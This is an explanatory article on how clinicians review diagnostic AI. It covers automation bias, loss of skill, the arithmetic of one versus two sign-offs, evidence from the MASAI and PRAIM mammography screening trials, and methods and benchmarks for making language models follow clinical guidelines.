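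People are worse at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for hidden objects missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The volunteers weren't clinicians checking an AI, but a radiologist who has agreed with the software a thousand times in a row also has little reason to expect an error in the next image. Experiments with frequent AI errors therefore probably overstate the share of errors that clinicians catch in daily work, unless the planted errors were unusually hard to spot.

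### Loss of skill

A reviewer who works with AI every day may slowly lose the ability to work without it and to notice its mistakes. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which software that marks possible growths on the live video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

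In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI software. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop can't be explained by trainees who had never learned the skill.

The finding may not reflect lost skill either. The researchers compared two periods and didn't assign doctors or patients at random. Critics have pointed out that colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so tired doctors may have missed more. Patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may also have differed from the earlier ones. Sánchez considers the finding a signal that needs confirmation. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to months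 with or without the software and then test all of them without it.

Patients may still gain more than they lose from the software even if their doctors' unaided skills really do decline. The decline would harm patients when the software failed or missed something a more skilled doctor would have caught. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes needs to know how well they detect problems without it, and could find out by switching it off for a random share of patients.

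Clinicians can also learn from AI. At Penda, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, and barely changed among those without it. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes before the AI pointed them out. Part of the drop may instead come from clinicians learning to write notes that wouldn't trigger an alert. But the contrast with colonoscopy makes sense, since AI Consult comments on work the clinician has already done, while the colonoscopy software does part of the looking.

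### Do first-contact clinicians or specialists catch more?

None of the studies above compares referring clinicians with treating clinicians on the same AI errors. A 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues comes closer than most. It gave radiologists and emergency or internal medicine doctors the same chest X-rays with the same advice, some of it wrong. Both groups were less accurate when the advice was wrong. However, people had written all of the advice, including the advice labelled as AI. The emergency doctors also had no patient to examine, which removed the main advantage that supporters of first-contact review claim for them.

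A trial in emergency departments that use AI software to detect fractures could settle the question. The emergency doctor would examine the patient, record a diagnosis, look at the AI's result and then record a final answer. A radiologist would do the same from the image and the referral, without knowing what the emergency doctor had decided. For a random half of patients, both would instead see the AI's result before recording anything. The trial would rely on errors the software makes in normal use, because planting errors in real patients' care would be unethical. The radiologist's formal report would follow as usual.

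The researchers would need to know which patients had a fracture. They could order CT scans for every patient on whom the AI and the two clinicians did not all agree, and for a random sample of the rest, because an error that all three made would otherwise go undetected. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model. Physicians in two Nigerian clinics judged patients' care plans without knowing which ones a language model had influenced. They also examined and treated those patients themselves, and laboratory tests provided a further check.

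Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that one group catches 50% of the AI's errors and the other 60%. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting that difference takes about 385 errors per group:

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

If the software were wrong about 5% of patients, the trial would need roughly 7,700 patients, each judged by both clinicians. The trial should count the right results that each clinician rejected as well as the wrong ones they accepted. Orthopaedic surgeons could judge the patients who reached a fracture clinic, but comparing the surgeons fairly with the emergency doctors would mean leaving out everyone who had already gone home with a missed fracture.

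## Whether one sign-off or two is safer

A hospital that can't choose between the referring and the treating clinician could ask both to sign off, but two sign-offs aren't automatically safer than one. A clinician can correct only the results that reach them, and each added reviewer may reject a correct diagnosis.

### Ten thousand patients

Suppose AI software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity tests 10,000 patients for a disease that 1% of them have. It flags 90 of the 100 patients with the disease and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 without it. Of the 8,920 negative results, 10 are wrong.

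Suppose also that a reviewing clinician corrects 60% of the AI errors they see, wrongly rejects 5% of the AI's true positives, and never turns a correct negative into a false alarm. All of these inputs are assumptions. The 60% is within the wide range that experiments on AI errors have found, but nobody has measured it for this sequence of clinicians.

The referring clinician reviews every result. The treating clinician sees only patients with a positive result, because nobody refers the others. If both review, the referring clinician goes first and refers the patients whose results still look positive.

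| Who reviews | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 990 |
| Referring clinician, every result | 8.5 | 396 |
| Treating clinician, positives only | 14.5 | 396 |
| Both, one after the other | about 13 | about 158 |

The missed cases come from these sums:

Referring clinician: (10 × 0.4) + (90 × 0.05) = 8.5

Treating clinician: 10 + (90 × 0.05) = 14.5

Both: 8.5 + (91.5 × 0.05) ≈ 13.1

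Although the two clinicians in this example are equally skilled, review by the treating clinician alone leaves more cases undetected than no review at all. The treating clinician never sees the 10 patients whom the AI missed, and wrongly rules out a few of the 90 whom it found. The effect of review depends on which results the clinician sees, whatever their job title. In this calculation, a radiologist who reads every image counts as the referring clinician, and an emergency doctor who opens only the flagged images counts as the treating clinician.

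Requiring the treating clinician to sign off as well as the referring clinician prevents 238 more false alarms but misses about 4.6 more cases, or one missed case for every 52 false alarms avoided. That could be worthwhile before major surgery, but it probably isn't if the next step is a blood test and the disease is a fast-growing cancer.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table gives the number of missed cases when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

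| Change | Nobody | Referring clinician | Treating clinician | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| Reviewers correct 30% of errors, not 60% | 10 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| Reviewers reject 1% of true positives, not 5% | 10 | 4.9 | 10.9 | 5.9 |
| The AI's sensitivity is 95%, not 90% | 5 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 11.4 |

The number of missed cases depends heavily on how often reviewers reject true positives, because the AI produces nine of them for each case it misses. A reviewer who corrects 60% of errors must reject fewer than 6.7% of true positives to leave fewer cases undetected than the AI alone. A treating clinician who can order a CT scan before ruling out disease may well reject far fewer than 5%, in which case the second sign-off causes far fewer missed cases.

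The 60% figure is probably too high for negative results, because only 1 in 892 of them is wrong and people are worse at spotting rare errors. If the referring clinician still corrected 60% of the false alarms but only 20% of the missed cases, 12.5 cases would go undetected. The clinician would have to catch 45% of the AI's misses to match having no review.

The trade-off between missed cases and false alarms also depends on how common the disease is. If 10% of patients had it, the second sign-off would prevent about five false alarms for each extra case missed, compared with 52 when 1% have it.

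Checking the negatives also takes a lot of time. At one minute each, the referring clinician would spend about 149 hours checking the 8,920 negative results and would find six missed cases, which is almost 25 hours per case. Checking the 1,080 positive results would take 18 hours.

### Two reviewers who saw the same answer

The figure of 158 false alarms depends on the two clinicians making mistakes independently. They probably don't, because both have seen the same AI output, the treating clinician usually knows that a colleague has already accepted it, and some patients are hard for everyone to diagnose.

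Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for the chance that two reviewers both miss the same error. They wrote it for AI systems that audit other AI systems, but it follows from the definition of correlation and applies equally to two clinicians:

P(both miss) = pA × pB + ρ × √[pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)]

Here pA and pB are each reviewer's chance of missing an error, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A ρ of 0 means that one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about the other's. If both miss errors equally often, a ρ of 1 means that they always miss the same ones. For two reviewers who each catch 60%:

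Independent: 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

Correlation of 0.5: 0.16 + (0.5 × 0.24) = 28%

With a correlation of 0.5, about 277 false alarms would therefore survive both reviews, rather than 158. At a correlation of 1, 396 would survive, and the second reviewer would prevent none. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many independent reviewers a correlated group is equivalent to. At a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and a group of any size is equivalent to no more than two.

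Correlation does reduce missed cases if the two clinicians tend to reject the same true positives, because the second then rejects fewer of the correct findings that the first accepted. With a correlation of 0.5 in those rejections as well, the pair would miss about 11 cases instead of 13.

Even a small correlation matters when errors are rare. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives an invented example in which a clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and a language model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%. By the formula above, a correlation of about 0.10 doubles the shared errors in this way.

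Different training or design doesn't guarantee independent errors. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, as one would expect if some inputs are hard for any program. Mammograms may have a similar problem. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that pairs of radiologists had missed. Amoei and colleagues cite this study as evidence that lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

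The overlap can grow when the clinician or the model sees the other's answer first. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a language model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first. The sample had only 58 cases, but the gap is large. A model that has read the clinician's opinion may falsely reassure the clinician, and the clinician may also give the model's answer too much weight.

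Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure the overlap between clinicians' errors and a language model's before using the model. Clinicians would record their diagnosis before seeing the model's, and the hospital would count the cases in which only the clinician was wrong, only the model was wrong, or both were. The proposal is sensible, but it requires so many cases that most hospitals could detect only a severe overlap. Under the example's error rates and a strict threshold for overlap, a clinician and model with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

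### Rules for combining two opinions

A hospital also needs a rule for when two reviewers disagree. It might require both to agree before a patient counts as positive, allow either to send the patient for more tests, or have a third reader settle disagreements. The table assumes that both reviewers now review all 10,000 results, including the negatives, with the same skill as before, and that the third reader judges independently.

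| Rule | Missed, independent reviewers | False alarms, independent reviewers | Missed, correlation 0.5 | False alarms, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 15.2 | 158 | 11.8 | 277 |
| Either may escalate | 1.8 | 634 | 5.2 | 515 |
| A third reader settles it | 4.2 | 348 | 6.3 | 372 |

A single reviewer of every result missed 8.5 cases and left 396 false alarms. Adding a third reader reduces both numbers, even when the first two reviewers' errors are correlated. The other rules reduce one number but increase the other. The usual referral route almost requires both clinicians to agree, because either one can stop the process. This is why a second sign-off there does so little to reduce missed cases.

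If the first two readers were independent, the third would have to settle only about 490 disagreements, which would take eight hours at a minute each. Having a second person read all 10,000 results takes far longer, another 167 hours. The table also makes the rule that either reviewer may escalate look better than it is, because it counts no false alarms by reviewers. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of the correct negatives, that rule would add about 177 false alarms.

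Breast screening provides real figures because many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read without seeing each other's decisions. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests and found 616 cancers, or one for every 4.8 recalls. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, or one for every 7.5 additional recalls. This roughly matches the calculation for letting a second reader escalate, which predicts more cancers found but fewer per recall.

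*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that arbitration, in which a third reader settles disagreements, can reduce recalls with very few additional cancers missed. But it works only if disagreements are revealed. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that second readers who could see the first decision seemed to copy some of the recalls, so those women bypassed arbitration and more of them had needless tests. British systems let the second reader see the first decision, and European guidelines make no recommendation on whether to allow this.

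Amoei and colleagues would apply the same principle when a clinician and an AI disagree, by sending the case to a second clinician who judges it independently. If the second clinician has already seen both answers, their review mostly adds another opinion about which one sounds better.

AI can also be the extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the mammogram went to a meeting of radiologists even when neither reader had thought it suspicious, but the AI couldn't overrule anyone.

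### MASAI, where the AI's score decides how many people read

The rules described so far give every patient the same number of reviewers. A hospital could instead use the AI's risk estimate to decide which patients need two reviewers. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this on more than 100,000 women, whom researchers randomly assigned after their mammograms.

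In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a study by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images without the AI's marks and then with them. They could refer a difficult mammogram to a consensus meeting, and a person always made the decision to recall. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

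Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found at screening. The main outcome, interval cancers, took longer to measure. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published those results in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval cancer counts below come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

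| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Interval cancers came to 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.2, so the AI-supported method passed. Some reports describe this as a 12% fall in interval cancers, but the difference could easily be due to chance, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also notes.

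The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so the extra detections account for most of the gain. Some of those cancers would have turned up at a later screen, and a few might never have caused harm. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. About half of these were high-grade, and so more likely to cause harm.

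The score worked well for choosing which women needed two readers. In the interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 women with a score of 10, one for every 212 with scores of 8 or 9, and one for about every 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. In that last group, a second reader would have spent a very long time for each extra cancer found.

Lång and colleagues deliberately let the score influence the radiologists. They hoped low scores would make radiologists less quick to recall healthy women and high scores would make them less likely to overlook a cancer. False positives didn't rise, so they saw no sign of harmful automation bias. But false positives wouldn't show whether radiologists missed cancers because they trusted low scores too much. The later, reassuring figures on interval cancers are better evidence on that danger.

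MASAI changed both the number of readers and the use of AI, and no group had two AI-supported readers for every woman, so the trial doesn't establish that one reader with AI is as good as two with AI. The comparison group may also have found fewer cancers than independent double reading would have, because its second radiologists could see the first radiologist's assessment.

The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced. It collected no data on race or ethnicity, a limitation that a breast radiologist raised in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). Many Swedish regions have already begun introducing the method.

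### PRAIM, where the AI questions a clear result

A German study called PRAIM examined a different arrangement, in which two radiologists still read every mammogram. If either found the images suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, with 119 radiologists reading the images.

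The software tagged mammograms as normal if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. It also had a "safety net" for those it rated highly suspicious. A radiologist first read such a mammogram without help, and if they judged it clear, an alert showed them the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

At least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer for 260,739 women. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the group without AI, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 women compared with 38.3.

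The safety net alerted radiologists to 2,233 mammograms that they had judged clear. They changed their minds about 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts they rejected were for cancers. Some of those rejections will have spared healthy women more tests, but others may have dismissed correct warnings, which a second sign-off is supposed to prevent.

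Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these mammograms, so reading them all once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI and recalls 15% lower, but those 20 women would have had to wait for symptoms or the next screen to be diagnosed.

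The tag may have made radiologists less careful. In the group without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. But these numbers are small, and the radiologists chose which viewer to use, so the two sets of mammograms may have differed.

That choice is the study's main weakness. Some radiologists, who could see the tags in their worklist, read the mammograms tagged normal in the AI viewer and the rest in another program. Cancer was therefore more common among the mammograms read without AI. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and checked their result in several ways, but the comparison is still less reliable than a randomised one. The study also has no figures yet on interval cancers, and at least one author was affiliated with Vara, which makes the software.

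### What screening can't settle

Neither study compared a referring clinician with a treating clinician. The reviewers were radiologists with similar skills looking at the same images, so the studies are a good test of adding a second reader but not of combining two kinds of knowledge. An emergency doctor who has examined a wrist and a radiologist who has read the X-ray may make less similar mistakes than two radiologists would. If so, combining their opinions would be more valuable, provided each formed an opinion before hearing the other's.

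Screening readers also answer a single question about people who mostly feel well. Women who are recalled have more tests before any treatment, and most women whose cancer the readers miss will have another screen within about two years. A patient with sudden chest pain may have a clot, a heart attack or a pulled muscle, and may not be able to wait for a third opinion. If one doctor suspects a clot and the other pneumonia, a vote can't settle which is right, so they need a test that distinguishes between the two.

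Using a score to decide how many reviewers a case needs is also harder outside screening, because a measure like AMIE's confidence is much worse than Transpara's scores at identifying which patients need a second clinician.

In MASAI's interim analysis, 114 of the 440 recalls among women whose mammograms had only one reader were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. The AI's score did not take these reports into account.

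## How clinical guidelines are built into diagnostic AI

Developers can build clinical guidelines into a diagnostic AI so that its output follows the same standard the reviewing clinician will use. They can rewrite a guideline as code, have the AI look up the text before it answers, reward the AI during training for following it, or run a separate check on the finished output. If two clinicians disagree about the AI's diagnosis, they can consult the guideline or ask a third clinician.

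### What a guideline contains

A typical recommendation names a group of patients, the criteria they must meet and the action to take. It often carries a grade for the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and recorded these details for each, along with its goal, date and country.

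The grade matters to a reviewer because many recommendations are optional. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) uses a German guideline on oral cancer in which grade A means that doctors "shall" do something, grade B "should" and grade 0 "may". A further label marks advice based on expert consensus because evidence is lacking. An AI has probably made a mistake if it omits a grade A recommendation, but it could be right to omit a grade 0 one.

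Guideline authors write for doctors, so their text is hard for software to apply. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) collected 300 NICE guidelines for *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, and these average 9,611 words each. A single word such as "urgent" can change what a recommendation requires, and guideline authors leave some conditions for the reader to infer. Other passages aren't about individual patients, such as NICE's advice that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain kind of scan.

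### Rules written as code

The oldest method is to rewrite guidelines by hand as if-then rules. MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to suggest which bacteria were causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Later researchers designed shared formats for whole guidelines, including Arden Syntax, PROforma and GLIF. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review, traces this work up to systems based on FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. Programmers can now write a guideline's logic in Clinical Quality Language (CQL) and run it on records in that format.

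*Vaccination Schedules Recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* reports that most decision support in daily use still runs on rules, which each organisation has to build and maintain itself, even when all of them start from the same source. Small practices without IT staff may use outdated rules. *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language* reports that turning prose into executable logic can change its meaning, so clinicians need to review the result.

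That review is expensive because it takes repeated rounds between developers and clinicians, who also have patients to see (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*). Researchers have therefore started asking language models to write the rules.

Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert NICE guidelines for pancreatic and lung cancer into executable rules (*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*). Claude listed the medical terms in the guideline, then the relationships between them, and then wrote the rules. Clinicians compared each rule with the original text and found that most were correct. Errors were usually missing details rather than wrong logic, and Claude rarely invented anything.

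Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 invented patients. On average, 89.4% of the program's recommendations were right (its precision), and it made 76.6% of the recommendations that the guideline called for (its recall). Many of the errors arose when the language model turned each patient's notes into facts for the program.

When a guideline is written as code, the same rules and facts always give the same answer, and a reviewer can trace that answer to a particular rule. The answer can still be wrong if the rule doesn't match the guideline or the facts about the patient are inaccurate.

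### Looking up the text before answering

Retrieval-augmented generation keeps the guideline as prose. The developer cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. To answer a question, the system converts it the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the language model's instructions before the model writes its answer.

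Lewis and colleagues built a system that retrieves passages from the NICE guidelines. They split the guidelines into 10,195 passages and combined search by meaning with keyword search. In 7,901 test queries, the system ranked the right passage first 81% of the time and in the top ten 99.1% of the time.

With retrieval, a reviewer can check the retrieved passage, and the developer can replace an old guideline without retraining the model. However, *Aegis* (2026), a paper on a lung cancer chatbot, points out that retrieval doesn't establish that the passages are relevant or that the answer represents them accurately. A stricter design lets the model select text from a guideline but not write its own. Lewis and colleagues describe such a chatbot for University College London Hospital. The chatbot found all the critical information in testing, but the test covered only six short documents.

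### One recommendation, two routes

NICE's pancreatic cancer guideline recommends offering people with obstructive jaundice a pancreatic protocol CT scan before draining the bile duct. Obstructive jaundice is a yellowing of the skin and eyes that occurs when something, such as a tumour in the pancreas, blocks the flow of bile. The scan shows the pancreas in detail, but it is harder to read once a drainage tube is in the duct.

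A retrieval system can go wrong in several ways with a 70-year-old man whose GP notes read "yellow eyes, dark urine, weight loss". It may fetch the wrong passage, because NICE also publishes guidance on gallstones and on jaundice in newborn babies. Even with the right passage, it can't tell from the notes whether the bile duct is blocked. Blood tests and an ultrasound scan would help to show this, and a good system would request the results rather than assume them. The passage may also omit an exception. For example, the scan it recommends uses a contrast dye, and this patient may once have reacted badly to it. A language model may have learned in its general training that this matters, but the retrieved text doesn't require it to check.

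Gupta and colleagues give this example of a coded rule, which means "offer the scan if the patient has obstructive jaundice":

offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("obstructive jaundice")

The program can't fetch the wrong passage, but the rule may translate the guideline poorly. This version doesn't mention drainage. When Gupta and colleagues had the model code the full recommendation, it consistently failed to treat drainage as a separate step. A program without that step would recommend the scan but would not warn a doctor who drained the duct first.

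Missing data can stop a guideline written as code from working without anyone noticing. If a letter in the record mentions "yellow eyes" but there is no entry for obstructive jaundice, the rule doesn't fire, and the clinician sees no recommendation and no warning. Eapen, Adaramewa and Li (2026), in *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language*, tried to fix this by having CQL send a language model yes-or-no questions about free text. The two models they tested were right 72% and 93% of the time, so the fix brings back some of the uncertainty that code is meant to remove.

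Exceptions that a guideline leaves unstated are a bigger problem when the guideline is coded as a rule than when its text is retrieved. The rule would recommend the scan for a patient who is allergic to the dye, or who is dying of another disease and wants no more tests, unless a programmer had thought of both cases.

### Answers with and without retrieval

Several recent studies have given language models the same questions with and without guideline text. Vollmer and colleagues asked five models 50 questions about the German oral cancer guideline. In *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* (2025), models had to choose the scan that the American College of Radiology recommends for each case. The table gives that study's result as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

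In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts judge answers to 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

| Study | What it measured | Effect of adding retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | Answers with invented or false content | Fell from 42% to 4% |
| *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* | Choice of scan by GPT-4.1 (F1 score) | Rose from 0.486 to 0.879 |
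| Lewis and colleagues | Share of o4-mini's answer that the guideline text supports | Rose from 34.8% to 99.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Factual accuracy of GPT-4o's answers | Fell by up to 6% |

The tests behind the first three results resembled open-book exams, because the questions or the correct answers came from the same guidelines that the system could look up. Kim and colleagues' system searched a much broader library of research papers, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. Only 22% of the passages it found were relevant, and together these covered a third of the statements that a correct answer needed. The models also cited irrelevant passages more often than relevant ones.

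A patient's case is usually closer to Kim's test, because nobody knows at the start which guideline applies. But Kim and colleagues used older models and a single search tool. They found that removing irrelevant passages and rewording the search improved results on harder questions, so much of the problem is fixable.

Retrieval seems to improve accuracy less in strong models. In Vollmer's study, the improvement was clear for three weaker models and uncertain for DeepSeek and GPT-5. In *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026), an eye-care system that retrieved guidelines was about as accurate as GPT-5.4 without them (62.7% and 63.4%) and worse at following instructions. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found only one study of retrieval in its field, in which retrieval made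 the answers more usable but no more accurate.

For a strong model, retrieval mainly adds a way to check the answer. In Vollmer's study, between 51% and 89% of citations were grounded in the guideline with retrieval, depending on the model, and none were without it. A reviewer therefore still has to open the cited passage. The study's accuracy scores need some caution because the experts could tell 98.5% of the time which answers had used retrieval. Vollmer and colleagues instead used another language model as the judge, and its scores closely matched the experts'.

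### AMIE for disease management

The most ambitious test of guideline retrieval covered here is Google's version of AMIE for managing illness over several visits. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts, one that chats with the patient and responds within seconds, and another that takes up to a minute to write a plan for tests and treatment.

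The planning part has access to 627 documents, 527 from NICE and 100 from BMJ Best Practice, a reference tool for clinicians. Together they are too long for the underlying Gemini model to take in at once. The system writes up to five searches, selects about six whole documents and reads them in full, which keeps recommendations in context. It then drafts four plans and merges them into one, with a citation for each recommendation. The software forces the citations into a fixed format, which makes them easy to trace but doesn't ensure that the cited document supports the advice.

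Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases, with three visits each. Actors played the patients by text chat, and the physicians could search the same documents as AMIE. Specialists rated the plans without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had written them.

| Specialists' rating | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall, first visit | 88% | 74% |
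| Treatment in line with guidelines, first visit | 89% | 75% |
| Treatment in line with guidelines, third visit | 93% | 81% |
| Treatment precise enough, first visit | 94% | 67% |

By the later visits, the difference in overall appropriateness between AMIE and the physicians was no longer statistically significant. AMIE still followed guidelines better, but the test favoured it. The cases came from the guidelines and had definite answers. The guidelines were British, while the physicians practised in Canada and India and had to look up advice they might not normally follow. A busy physician also can't read six long documents in a minute. Google's parent company funded the study. Palepu and colleagues say AMIE is not ready for clinical care.

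The trial didn't test AMIE without guidelines, so it can't show how much they contributed. A separate test of 600 questions about medicines provides some evidence. Looking up drug information raised AMIE's accuracy from 52.8% to 73.8% on easier questions and from 50.6% to 57.9% on harder ones. But the researchers had selected questions that Gemini could answer only with the drug's label, which favours looking things up.

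### Do models follow the guidelines they have?

Early results were poor. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested versions of Llama 2 on the hospital records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis or one of three other abdominal diseases. They used Llama 2 because privacy rules kept them from sending the records to stronger commercial models. Each model started with the patient's history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans before making a diagnosis. All the guidelines call for a physical examination, but one model requested it for only 63.9% of patients. None of the models consistently ordered the necessary blood tests, and they often failed to recommend the right treatment for severe disease.

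Newer models recognise far more guideline content but don't reliably act on it. Tan and colleagues turned each guideline recommendation they studied into a conversation and tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025. The models recognised the content of 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations, but followed only 21.8% to 63.2% when they had to continue the conversation themselves. GPT-5 followed the most recommendations. It also named the right guideline most often, but did so less than 30% of the time, so a reviewer shouldn't trust a source that a model cites from memory.

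Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, removed the need for memory by giving 16 models the guideline itself. They tested both the final decision and the steps that led to it. Another language model scores how well each of the model's steps matches a step in the guideline, from 0 to 1. An algorithm then pairs up the steps in order, and the pathway cost is:

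cost = average of (1 − match score) over all paired steps

If three pairs of steps score 1, 0.5 and 0, the cost is (0 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 50%. A lower cost means the model followed the guideline more closely. The model received the whole case at once in one version of the test and had to ask the patient one question at a time in the other.

| Model | Right decision, whole case | Cost, whole case | Right decision, asking questions | Cost, asking questions |
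|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 32.4% | 45.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 28.4% | 23.7% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 65.1% | 44.6% | 28.7% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 26.6% | 63.7% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 66.7% | 42.4% | 35.1% | 68.3% |

Even the best models got about a quarter of the cases wrong when they were given the guideline and all the facts. They did much worse when they had to ask for the facts. Some of that drop was due to format, since GPT-5.4 failed to complete a quarter of its conversations in the required way. But Claude completed 99% of its conversations, and its accuracy still fell by 30 percentage points.

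GPT-5.4 followed the guideline's steps most closely when it had the whole case, but it made fewer correct decisions than Claude. A model can also reach the right decision after skipping a step, which might be harmless for one patient and dangerous for another. The pathway cost doesn't distinguish harmless skips from dangerous ones, and it would also penalize a doctor who asked sensible questions in a different order. All the cases were synthetic, and companies have released newer models since.

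### Training a model to follow guidelines

Developers can include guidelines in a model's training text, as the developers of Meditron, a family of medical models, did with NICE's guidelines among others. In the study by Lewis and colleagues, the guideline text supported 43% of a small Meditron model's output, compared with 34.8% of o4-mini's output without retrieval and 99.5% with it. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that training a model on guidelines does not replace retrieving them when it answers.

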